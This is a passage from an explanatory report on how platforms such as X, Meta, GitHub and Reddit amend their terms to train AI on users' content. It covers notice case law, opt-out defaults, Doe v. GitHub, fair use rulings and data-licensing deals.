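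The verbs in Twitter's terms are broad, which favours X. The phrase "later developed" gives X weaker support, because it describes media and distribution methods, and training a model is neither. Twitter's terms also long included a promise that changes would "not be retroactive". If X needed the 2024 wording to train on posts, that promise makes it hard to apply the wording to posts from 2012. If the older wording was enough, X has to defend a reading that its own explanatory note didn't suggest.

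### How companies change the terms

Nearly all platforms reserve the right to change their terms unilaterally. To do so, the company writes a new version, announces a date and treats anyone who keeps using the service after that date as having agreed. The edits can be small. In June 2026 the Platform Governance Archive reported that the Chinese messaging service WeChat had dropped the word "permanent" from a promise about deletion.

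The leading American case, *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), arose from an acquisition. Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from AOL, and Talk America then took over that business. Talk America added new charges, a clause sending disputes to private arbitration, a ban on class actions and a choice of New York law. It posted the new contract on its website but, Douglas alleged, never told him. He paid by automatic charges to his credit card and had no reason to visit the site. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. Continuing to use a service can count as agreement only after the customer has received proper notice.

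Later decisions made it harder for companies to avoid this rule. The grocery chain Safeway had customers agree in advance to check its terms before each online order. A federal judge in California still refused to hold them to a change they had received no notice of, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the judgment in 2017. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), Amazon argued that it had emailed new terms to its delivery drivers, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against the company because it hadn't shown that the email gave adequate notice.

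A company that notifies users of new terms can usually show that they agreed to them. In 2016 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Facebook's users had accepted its updated terms because the company had emailed them and put a notification in their accounts, and they had kept using the site. But he declined to enforce the clause in those terms that chose California law, because it would have deprived Illinois users of the protection of their state's biometric data law.

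These courts asked whether a reasonable person would have noticed the change in terms and what the customer did next. None required proof that customers had read the new terms. The cases mostly concerned arbitration, prices and choice of law, so they offer only indirect guidance on whether an amendment can extend a copyright licence to posts that users published years earlier.

Consumer protection law is stricter on that point. On February 13, 2024, FTC staff published *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*. It warns that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it collects data under one set of privacy promises, then starts training on that data and tells people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

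The staff pointed to two earlier cases. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and applied the new version to data it already held. It settled with the FTC in 2004. The genetic testing company 1Health settled in 2023 over a similar change, which let it share customers' data with more kinds of companies.

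The warning is staff guidance and created no new rule, so the FTC would still have to prove its case against each company. Because the warning uses the word "surreptitious", it also may not cover a company that announces the change openly. In its 2014 letter about WhatsApp, the FTC was stricter and asked for users' affirmative consent, not just an announcement.

### What an opt-out default does

Many companies that amend their terms to allow AI training also add a setting to control it. Under an opt-out default, the company uses the data unless the user turns this off, as GitHub does with Copilot sessions. The company can then say that everyone had a choice, but how many people exercise it depends mostly on the default.

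Few platforms publish how many users refuse AI training, but researchers have measured refusals in similar settings. In 2010 the American advertising industry began putting an icon on online ads that people could click to opt out of targeting based on their browsing. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions on an advertising exchange came from users who had opted out. England's health service lets patients refuse the use of their records for research and planning. After a public controversy in 2021 prompted over a million refusals, the refusal rate was still only a little over 5%.

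Many people refuse when a company has to ask them. Since 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. About a year later the analytics firm Flurry estimated that roughly a quarter of users worldwide agreed.

The table applies these rates to an imaginary platform with 100 million users. The last row uses the 2.1% from Lawenda's study of websites and assumes that users would turn on training at the same rate as site owners turned on a refusal.

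| What the platform does | Rate applied | Users whose content it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Trains unless the user objects, with little publicity | 0.23% object | 99.77 million |
| Trains unless the user objects, after a public controversy | 5% object | 95 million |
| Asks every user yes or no | 25% agree | 25 million |
| Trains only if the user finds a setting and switches it on | 2.1% switch it on | 2.1 million |

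If the 25 million people who would say yes would also never opt out, then even after a public controversy, an opt-out default brings in 70 million people who would have refused if asked. This estimate is rough, because the advertising figure counts impressions rather than people, and Apple's question uses the word "tracking", which probably puts some people off. But even if each rate were wrong by a factor of two, the defaults would still produce very different totals.

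The share of users who opt out can also be misleading. On most platforms a small minority writes most of the posts, and those people are more likely to follow changes to the terms. For example, an opt-out by 5% of users could remove 30% of the text. A company that cares about quality therefore has a reason to worry about opt-outs even when few people use them.

Some companies use designs between these two defaults. When Anthropic asked Claude users about training in 2025, it showed every existing user a notice with a large accept button and the training permission already switched on, so anyone who clicked through quickly agreed to it.

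### Meta's commercial terms

In October 2026 Meta tried to treat continued use as agreement to AI crawling by businesses on Facebook and Instagram, including news publishers, which have more legal resources than ordinary users. Its Commercial Terms of March 2024 had no clause on crawling, and its advertising terms of August 2025 let it crawl only advertisers' sites, according to Kubicki (2026) in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*. The new Commercial Terms would have covered any business use of Meta's products, even by a company that had never bought an advertisement.

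Stephen Beale of The Steampunk Explorer noticed the wording in Meta's terms early in the month. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping* that businesses that stayed on Meta's platforms after October 30 would authorise it to send scrapers to any site "associated with your products or services". The clause also let Meta create "test credentials" for access, which might have taken a crawler past a login page. Another sentence, reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026), allowed Meta to use any content it found on those sites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products.

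Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, brought the clause to wide attention on October 15. Three legal experts told it that Meta could use the terms to argue that it may scrape news sites and train AI on them. The blogger Nick Heer saw no way to opt out except by deleting the account. In *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (2026), he suggested that Meta may have sought permission because American courts have disagreed about whether training is fair use, and a company that has permission doesn't need to win that argument.

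Meta changed the text on October 16, removing the word "train" and limiting the use of scraped content to "advertising and business products" (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, wrote on X the same day that the update was meant to help the company pull accurate information about products for sale on other websites, for use in advertisements and recommendations. He added that it was "not about scraping news sites". Meta also maintained that the terms didn't change how it uses crawlers.

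Stone's explanation makes sense for a shop, since an advertisement for shoes should show the current price. But the clause covered any content on the site, not only product information. The edit didn't settle the matter either. Manic (2026), in *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms*, pointed out that Meta kept the word "develop", and a company could develop an AI tool for writing advertisements by training it on articles.

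On October 23 Meta postponed the terms to November 20, to allow more time to explain "what's changing and what's not". It told Reuters that site owners could still use robots.txt to state their preferences. Rijo (2026) noted in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* that the contract didn't mention robots.txt. A publisher would therefore have had to rely on a statement that Meta could withdraw. Angela Mills Wade of the European Publishers Council argued that any use beyond what the requested service needs should require "separate, express authorisation".

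Five days later, on October 28, Meta promised a full consultation with industry groups, and the Oslo District Court suspended the terms in Norway until it could rule on whether they were lawful. Ten media companies brought the case, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026), though other reports counted 180 companies behind it. Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, who chairs the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association, said the court had accepted two of the publishers' main points, that Meta holds a dominant market position and that the terms are unreasonable.

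According to *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, Associated Press, 2026), the association demanded that Meta respect publishers' refusals of scraping, use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement, and not hide publishers on its platforms for declining the terms. Without the last condition, a publisher that declined the terms could lose its readers.

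The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry into Meta's commercial terms on October 30. According to the CMA (2026), the terms could let Meta use content from businesses' websites to build its own products, including AI features, without giving those businesses a choice about whether or how their content is used. The CMA is examining whether Meta is dominant and, if so, whether it abused that position. The inquiry covers the existing terms and the revisions, and its first stage should run until January 2027, according to the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026). The CMA has reached no finding. Meta said it welcomed the chance to explain its approach.

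A Brazilian court also issued a preliminary injunction, and two American senators, a Democrat and a Republican, asked Meta to withdraw the terms. On November 5 Meta took down the preview of the new text and paused changes to four sets of terms without setting a new date. Rijo (2026), in *Meta halts its Nov 20 terms*, observed that Meta's notice does not rule out the return of the same text. The advertising terms still in force let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for AI training, according to Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*. A publisher that buys advertisements may therefore already have granted Meta some of the permissions that prompted the protests.

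Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, argued that by asking for permission to use creative works for its products, Meta implicitly acknowledged that it needs permission. This goes a little too far, because companies often avoid lawsuits by buying or requesting rights they may not need. Her other complaint, that Meta was using its market power to compel consent, is harder to answer. It also applies to people with no trade association to represent them, since Meta already trains on the public posts of adults who use Facebook and Instagram.

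### The case for treating acceptance as consent

Defenders of the platforms can argue that people are generally held to the mortgages, rental agreements and insurance policies they sign, even if they haven't read every page. A platform publishes its terms, usually announces changes, charges most users nothing, and lets them leave. It could hardly negotiate individually with hundreds of millions of people.

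The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave the best-known version of this argument in 1960. He accepted that people don't agree to the individual clauses of a standard form, but thought they do agree to the few terms they discussed, to the general type of transaction, and to any other terms that are not unreasonable or indecent. He called this last kind of agreement blanket assent.

This argument explains a good deal about platforms. Someone who posts a photograph wants strangers to see it, so they can't reasonably object to the company copying it to a server in another country, even if they never read the word "worldwide" in the terms. The argument is also strong against someone who joined X in 2025, when the licence named AI training and newspapers had reported the change.

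Accepting the terms of service is harder to treat as consent when a platform later amends them and counts continued use as agreement. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that even someone who only travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day isn't free to leave his country. He compared the labourer to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who doesn't accept the captain's authority just by not jumping into the sea. Leaving a website is much easier than emigrating, but a photographer whose customers all find her on Instagram would lose her only source of customers. Leaving also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from her posts.

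Blanket assent also can't explain the results in the table. If people who stay under an opt-out default had chosen to allow training, a similar number should agree when asked directly. In the closest comparisons, far fewer do.

### The case against

Critics reply that hardly anyone reads the terms. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 online software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, nearly all of them missed a clause in the terms that required them to hand over their first-born child.

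People who posted before generative AI existed wouldn't have learned, even by reading the terms carefully, that their posts might be used to train it. They also can't easily withdraw their permission. A company can leave a person's posts out of its next training set, but it has no reliable and inexpensive way to remove their influence from a finished model. Developers replace their models often, so withdrawing permission may still have some effect later, provided that the company doesn't build the new model on the old one's weights.

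Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, writing about consent in medicine in 1986, distinguished two meanings of the word. The first is a person's own decision to authorise something, made with understanding and without control by others. The second is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. A patient can sign the form without authorising anything in the first sense. Platforms that cite a user's click on the terms of service as consent are relying on the second meaning, while angry users are talking about the first.

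The distinction explains why both sides can be sincere, and why users feel wronged by a change that a court would enforce. But the same reasoning applies to the clause that lets a platform display users' posts. Users didn't read that clause either, and almost nobody thinks that displaying the posts is a violation. If unread terms never amount to consent, critics have to explain why displaying posts is acceptable and training on them isn't. They also have to show that training needs consent at all, since the law allows many uses of other people's work without it.

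Acceptance is best understood as covering the uses people would expect, while a company needs a separate agreement for uses that would surprise them. Llewellyn came close to this view when he excluded unreasonable terms from blanket assent. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential American summary of contract law, has a similar rule: a term drops out of a standard form if the company had reason to believe the customer would have refused the deal had they known about it. Courts have used the rule mainly in insurance disputes, and many American states haven't adopted it.

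On this view, whether training on a post needs a separate agreement depends on when the user posted it and what the company had told them by then. Someone who posted on Twitter in 2012 has a strong claim that the company should have asked, and someone who joined X in 2025 has a weaker one. A business that buys Meta's advertisements might expect a crawler to check its prices but not to copy its archive. If companies had to ask, Apple's experience suggests that about three-quarters of people might refuse. A company could offer something in return, such as payment or a better service, and the number who then agreed would be much better evidence of consent than the number who stayed on the platform.

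## GitHub: public code, Copilot and developers' sessions

GitHub has trained AI on its users' work in two stages. It launched Copilot in 2021 with a model trained on public code, which anyone could have downloaded. Since April 24, 2026, it has also trained on what individual programmers do while Copilot is running, which only the company operating the tool can record. The first stage led to a lawsuit over open-source licences that is still unresolved. For the second, GitHub relies mainly on its own terms.

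### The purchase and the first Copilot

Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it would buy GitHub for $7.5 billion in shares, and completed the purchase that October. GitHub then had about 28 million developers and 85 million repositories. Many of the developers distrusted Microsoft, whose former chief executive Steve Ballmer had called the open-source operating system Linux a cancer. His successor, Satya Nadella, promised that GitHub would "operate independently" and that developers could go on using whatever programming languages, tools and operating systems they liked.

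The assurances addressed developers' worry that Microsoft would favour its own products. They didn't cover training AI on users' code, which few people were thinking about in 2018. The promised independence lasted about seven years, until August 2025, when GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced that he was leaving and Microsoft moved GitHub into its CoreAI division instead of appointing a successor.

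GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and began charging individuals $10 a month for it a year later. Its model, Codex, came from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI's paper on Codex describes a research version, a GPT-3 model trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code that OpenAI collected in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories. A separate production version powered Copilot. GitHub said its training data came from public sources, including GitHub's public repositories, but never published a full list.

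Microsoft could have collected this code without owning GitHub. Google's DeepMind trained AlphaCode on public GitHub code in the same period, and the daVinci-LLM team later crawled it too. Anyone with enough storage and time could do the same.

Ownership mattered more for control of downloads, distribution of Copilot and records of its use than for the code itself. A different owner might have blocked OpenAI's downloads, charged for them or sued, but Microsoft had no reason to do that to its own partner. Microsoft also owned Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, so it could offer Copilot to programmers where they already worked. Their use of Copilot then produced records of accepted and rejected suggestions that no rival could download.

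### What open-source licences ask for

Much public code is released under open-source licences, which let other people use and modify it on certain conditions. The most common condition is attribution, which means that a copy must keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence text. The short and popular MIT licence requires little else. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known share-alike (or "copyleft") licence, someone who distributes a program containing GPL code must also release the source of the whole program under the GPL.

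Copilot makes these conditions hard to meet. When it suggests a twenty-line function, the code has no author's name on it, and the programmer can't easily tell whether the model composed the function or reproduced someone's file. If the function is a copy of GPL code and the programmer puts it in a commercial product, the product may breach a licence the programmer never saw.

GitHub considered such copying rare. It first estimated that about 0.1% of suggestions might contain verbatim snippets from the training data, and later put the figure at about 1% for matches longer than roughly 150 characters. At a million suggestions a day, 1% would be 10,000 possible copies a day. In 2022 GitHub added a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code, but users had to turn it on.

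Users give GitHub a separate licence under its terms of service when they upload code, but that licence is too limited to settle the matter. For most of Copilot's history, it let GitHub store, parse and display content as needed to provide its service, and stated that GitHub gained no right to sell the content. Users also granted it to GitHub, while OpenAI trained Codex. OpenAI would have had to argue that GitHub had passed the permission on, or find another basis for copying the code.

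Uploaders also can't use GitHub's terms to grant rights they never had. Suppose a programmer copies a GPL project written by forty other people into a public repository. The GPL allows this, but those forty people may never have opened a GitHub account, and the programmer can't waive their license conditions for them. A great deal of open-source code reached GitHub this way.

### Doe v. GitHub

On November 3, 2022, two anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California. One of their lawyers, Matthew Butterick, wrote in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (2022) that the suit was on behalf of possibly millions of GitHub users. *Class Action Against GitHub Copilot* (Waters, 2022) reports that he believed the case was the first American class action over the training and output of AI systems.

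The *Class Action Complaint* (2022) relied on copyright-information law, trademark law, California privacy and competition law, and several contracts, but it didn't claim ordinary copyright infringement. One reason, according to the law firm Skadden's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss Sheds Light* (2023), is that open-source licences generally don't restrict how people use the code, so the plaintiffs could hardly argue that training itself was forbidden. They argued instead that eleven of the licences available on GitHub require attribution, a copyright notice and a copy of the licence, and that Copilot provided none of these. American authors must also register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few open-source programmers do.

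Their main claim was under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1202(b) forbids removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a licence notice, when the remover has reason to know that this will help infringement. Bersh (2026) explains in the *Stanford Law Review* that the section attracts plaintiffs because it has no fair use defence, doesn't require them to show that the work qualifies for copyright, and allows damages out of proportion to the harm. The minimum award is $2,500 per violation. The programmers assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one unlawful output, counted three violations per output, and calculated damages of $9 billion.

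The companies have since defeated most of the claims.

| Claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Removing copyright information, or distributing copies without it (DMCA, section 1202(b)(1) and (3)) | Survived the first ruling in May 2023. The judge rejected it in January 2024 and finally in June 2024, and the appeals court agreed in September 2026. |
| Other DMCA claims (section 1202(a) and (b)(2)) | The judge dismissed them in May 2023, and the plaintiffs dropped them. |
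| Breach of open-source licences | Survived the first ruling. Still before the district court. |
| Breach of GitHub's own terms and privacy policy | The judge dismissed it in 2023. The plaintiffs brought a narrower claim, against GitHub alone, for selling licensed code. Still before the district court. |
| Business interference, unjust enrichment, unfair competition, negligence | The judge dismissed them in 2023. The plaintiffs rewrote them, and in January 2024 he ruled that federal copyright law displaces them. |
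| Fraud, false designation of origin, California consumer privacy | The judge dismissed them in 2023, and the plaintiffs dropped them. |
| Civil conspiracy, declaratory relief | The judge dismissed them permanently in 2023. |

In their fraud claim, the plaintiffs alleged that GitHub had promised its users not to sell or distribute licensed code outside GitHub, according to The Stack's *Microsoft GitHub sued over Copilot*. The surviving claim about selling code partly overlaps with the fraud claim but does not require proof that GitHub intended to deceive anyone.

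In the first ruling, Judge Jon Tigar found that the plaintiffs couldn't seek damages because they hadn't shown Copilot reproducing any of their own code. They then tested Copilot, and the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes the results three of them reported. One gave Copilot the first few lines of a program he had published under the GPL, and it produced the rest with only cosmetic differences. The companies objected that the programmers had manufactured their own injury, since nobody else was likely to type those prompts. Tigar let the three seek damages and left how much harm they had suffered to be decided later.

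Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim despite the new examples. Another Skadden note, *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024), reports that he agreed with GitHub that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes copyright management information from an identical copy of a work. The plaintiffs themselves had alleged that Copilot more often produced modified copies than verbatim ones. In September 2024, Tigar allowed an immediate appeal on whether the copy must be identical, according to Sinatra's *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (2024).

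On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury but held that Copilot doesn't "remove" anything. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that Copilot and Codex create new works that never contained the copyright information. Similarly, someone who writes out a chapter from memory without naming its author may well infringe copyright, but hasn't torn the title page out of the book. This reasoning fits the words of the statute, but it is harder to accept when the output is "essentially verbatim", as the complaint alleged, because few people would call a near-perfect copy a new work.

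The plaintiffs also tried to argue on appeal that the companies removed copyright information while preparing the training data, which is closer to what most angry developers object to. The judges refused to consider this argument because the plaintiffs had not raised it properly, writing that the complaint "is not about training. It just isn't." Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, notes that a better-argued case might end differently. To bring one, a plaintiff would need evidence of how the companies cleaned their data, which outsiders don't have.

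The ruling divided people who usually favour open code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had filed a brief against the programmers' theory, and Mullin (2026), writing for the group in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the ruling a win for internet users. The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations had backed the programmers. Duane O'Brien, who heads the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the court had answered a narrow question and hadn't decided whether the companies honoured the developers' licences.

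That question is still before the district court. The companies argued early on that GitHub's terms of service grant broad rights that override the open-source licences, according to the law firm Finnegan, but Tigar let the licence claim go ahead. To win it, the programmers must show that the licences bound the companies and that Copilot's output counts as a copy under them. The companies can reply that they never accepted the licences because they didn't need them, which is true only if copyright law already allowed the training.

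### Fair use as the other ground

GitHub's leaders took that position from the day Copilot appeared, when Nat Friedman, then chief executive, wrote that "training ML systems on public data is fair use". If he was right, the licences' conditions don't apply to training, because fair use doesn't require the copyright holder's permission.

American courts weigh four factors when they decide whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. When they look at purpose, they consider whether the use is commercial and whether it "transforms" the work into something with a new purpose or character.

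Copilot is a commercial product, but it uses existing code to help people write different programs. Code is also more functional than a novel, and copyright protects functional works less strongly. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court found it fair for Google to copy about 11,500 lines of the Java programming language's interface for Android. Copilot's developers copied whole files, which weighs against fair use. The effect on the market is complicated for both sides. Open-source code usually costs nothing, so its authors would struggle to prove lost sales, but they may still lose something, because a programmer who gets a function from Copilot never visits the project, reports a bug or learns the author's name.

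No appeals court has yet ruled on whether training a model to generate text or images is fair use. Two federal judges in San Francisco addressed the question in June 2025, in cases about books. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the remaining claims. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he warned that other authors with better evidence would often win. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the plaintiffs have asked him for permission to appeal, citing the divergent rulings so far.

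The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross Intelligence in the Westlaw case concerned a different kind of AI, a search engine meant to answer plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages that the writers labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant. Many writers took the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. The trial judge found that the memos had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying. Ross's search engine returned only the judges' words, so its users never saw these headnotes.

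Ross lost anyway. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's material for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, hoped to replace Westlaw, and advertised directly against it. The opinion states that Ross's AI was not generative, because it created no new expression. The trial judge had made the same distinction in 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. But lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

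GitHub has a better argument about purpose than Ross had, because Copilot writes new code while Ross built a search engine. Copilot also doesn't compete with any single author in the way Ross competed with Westlaw. But the comparison helps the programmers too, because Copilot sometimes shows users the programmers' own code, and Ross lost even though it never showed users the headnotes.

Another part of the trial judge's reasoning could matter more for platforms. He counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever used its material for AI training (Ballard Spahr, 2025). The more deals platforms sign with AI developers, the easier it is to show that such a market exists. A programmer who has given code away under the MIT licence would find it harder to claim a share of that market.

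Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, objects especially to how the Third Circuit handled merger. Under this doctrine, copyright doesn't protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the underlying idea. Many short functions have only one or two sensible forms, so if courts apply merger narrowly, more of the snippets that Copilot reproduces could count as protected code.

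The Westlaw ruling may not stand, because Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. Ross argues that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. In April, however, the same court refused to block UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes, from posting copyrighted technical standards, and found that use transformative. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, cautioned that AI companies may not find the precedent easy to apply. Neither decision binds the California courts hearing the case against GitHub.

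### The policy of April 2026

The second stage began on April 24, 2026, when new terms let GitHub train on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opt out. The data include prompts, outputs, code context, comments users write, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who had already opted out of GitHub collecting such data for product improvements remain opted out.

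The policy exempts the Business and Enterprise plans and any repository that an enterprise owns. Students and teachers who get Copilot Pro free are exempt too, as heise's *Only with opt-out* reported. GitHub doesn't train on issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project) or discussions.

GitHub may share the data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, and they may use it to develop their own AI. A user's opt-out also applies to the affiliates. GitHub says it won't give the data to outside AI companies for their own training. It may still hire service providers to help train its models if they use the data only for that work, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. The restriction on outside companies is a change from the first stage, when OpenAI trained the model behind the first Copilot.

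On the same day, GitHub rewrote the licence that covers everything users upload so that it explicitly extends to affiliates and to improving AI models. GitHub says its opt-out applies to inputs, outputs and context, so it doesn't appear to cover code in a public repository. The new terms close much of the gap in the old ones for public code that users wrote themselves, but they can't waive the rights of authors who never agreed to them. GitHub can also add products to the policy later, and says the same commitments would apply to them.

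GitHub's main reason for the policy is that models learn more from real work than from public files, and it plans to train on its own employees' sessions as well as those of Microsoft's staff. It also describes the policy as established industry practice, pointing to similar terms at Microsoft, Anthropic and JetBrains. The comparison is fair, but users don't necessarily like a practice because it is common. A programmer who dislikes the policy may find much the same default at a competitor.

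Developers complained most that the setting applies to a whole account, so someone willing to share sessions from a hobby project must also share those from a confidential one, or share nothing. Others asked GitHub to at least offer a discount to users who agree, since it sells the models that their data improve.

### One private file in a Copilot session

Suppose Ana, a freelance programmer with a Copilot Pro account, keeps a file she wrote for a client, `pricing.py`, in her own private repository. She has never changed the training setting. GitHub promises not to train on the file while it is stored on GitHub's servers.

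On Monday Ana opens the file and starts typing a new discount rule. Copilot sends the code around her cursor to a model, perhaps with pieces of related files, and the model suggests six lines. Ana accepts them, then changes one number. GitHub may now keep the snippet it received, the suggestion, her correction, the file's name and information about how the repository is organised. Filters screen for passwords, access keys and personal data, and GitHub says it de-identifies or aggregates data where possible. A password filter isn't designed to remove a discount formula, though the formula may be the most sensitive thing in the file.

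Ana works on `pricing.py` for a month. Each request contains only a fragment of the file, but together the requests may cover most of it. GitHub has still kept its promise about stored code, because it never read the file from her repository to train on it.

When Ana turns the setting off in June, GitHub stops collecting her data. In its summary of the terms, GitHub doesn't say that it will discard what it collected earlier. She can ask it to delete her personal data, but her client's formula may not count as personal data.

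Ana's opt-out also covers only her own sessions. If she invites another freelancer, Ben, to work on the repository, and he uses Copilot with training switched on, his sessions can send the same lines to GitHub. As GitHub describes its policy, Ana cannot switch off training for the repository itself. She would have to ask Ben to change his settings and trust that he had.

If the client gave Ana a seat on its own Copilot Business plan, or kept the file in a repository owned by its enterprise account, GitHub wouldn't train on any of these sessions, because the account would belong to a customer with a different contract.

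### Why GitHub exempts business customers

GitHub correctly says that a Data Protection Agreement governs the accounts that organisations provide, but it doesn't explain why organisations got such an agreement and individuals didn't.

Part of the answer is that an employee usually doesn't own the code they write at work, so the employer could object that the employee had no right to let GitHub train on it. A company may also owe confidentiality to its own customers. But Ana is in the same position, because her contract probably gives the client the rights in `pricing.py`. GitHub leaves it to her to notice the problem and change the setting.

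Price doesn't explain the exemption either. In 2025 GitHub charged $39 a month for Pro+, its most expensive individual plan, and $19 per user for Business. A programmer could pay twice as much as a company paid per employee and still be included in the training programme by default.

Bargaining power is a better explanation. A bank with 5,000 programmers has lawyers who read the contract, and GitHub would lose 5,000 subscriptions if they rejected it, but only one if Ana left. Organisations, unlike individuals, can also set rules for everyone who works on their code. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires the university's own Business or Enterprise licences for work on its code, unless someone gets written approval in advance to use a personal plan with training switched off.

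GitHub also exempts students and teachers, who pay nothing and have little power over it, so bargaining power isn't the only reason for an exemption. GitHub may have wanted to avoid student privacy laws, or to keep the goodwill of people who will choose tools for future employers.

Business customers' sessions are probably among the most useful GitHub could get, because they record large teams maintaining complicated software. GitHub still chose not to train on them by default, presumably because it expected those customers to reject the terms. It could have treated individual users the same way and offered a discount to those who opted in. GitHub would have collected less data, but it would have learned how much those users value their sessions.

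## How Reddit and Stack Overflow sell access to what users wrote

GitHub keeps Copilot users' sessions for itself and its affiliates, but Reddit and Stack Overflow have sold access to their users' posts to outside AI developers. Anyone could once download most of those posts for free. Neither company owns the posts, so the buyers are paying for access rather than the copyright.

### What a buyer gets that a scraper doesn't

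Buyers pay partly for speed. Google's deal gives it access to Reddit's Data API, which lets programs request data directly and provides new posts as people write them. A scraper has to keep revisiting pages to find changes. Speed matters little for pre-training, but a chatbot that looks up reports of a current service outage needs that day's posts.

The interface also delivers each comment as a structured record with its author, time, score and the comment it replies to. A scraper can recover much of this from a web page, but its developer has to work out the page's layout, and do so again when the layout changes.

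Votes are useful in post-training. In 2022 researchers at Stanford built a set of 385,000 human preferences from Reddit by comparing pairs of replies to the same post. They inferred that readers preferred the later reply if it had the higher score despite having had less time to collect votes. They left out pairs in which the earlier reply scored higher, because the extra time might explain its lead. The method therefore needs exact times as well as scores. OpenAI had used votes more crudely for GPT-2, which it trained on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points.

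Steve Huffman, Reddit's co-founder and chief executive, said on the company's second-quarter earnings call in July 2026 that buyers use Reddit's data for training, for post-training "to teach models how to talk", as a search index, and for grounding (transcript, Reddit, 2026). Grounding means finding text relevant to a user's question and basing the answer on it.

A deal also gives the buyer some legal protection. Users grant Reddit a licence that it can pass on, and a company that has sold access is unlikely to sue the buyer for using it. As at GitHub, the licence doesn't cover other people's work that users have posted, such as a newspaper article pasted into a comment.

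### The duty to delete

Reddit promised in its Public Content Policy of May 2024 that its partners would have to respect users' decisions to delete their content. In its lawsuit against Anthropic, it described a system that automatically notifies licensees of deletions. Reddit advises ordinary developers to clear stored user content every 48 hours.

Suppose Dana posts on Reddit about a miscarriage under a username her friends would recognise, and deletes the post two days later. A scraper that copied the page on the first day won't detect the deletion unless it revisits the page. A licensee gets a notice and has to remove the post from its stored copies, but the notice comes too late for any model already trained on the post. Dana has to delete the post itself, because closing her Reddit account would leave it online without her username.

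Reddit hasn't published its contracts with Google and OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the companies must act or whether anyone checks. Still, Dana could hardly get a similar promise from Google by herself.

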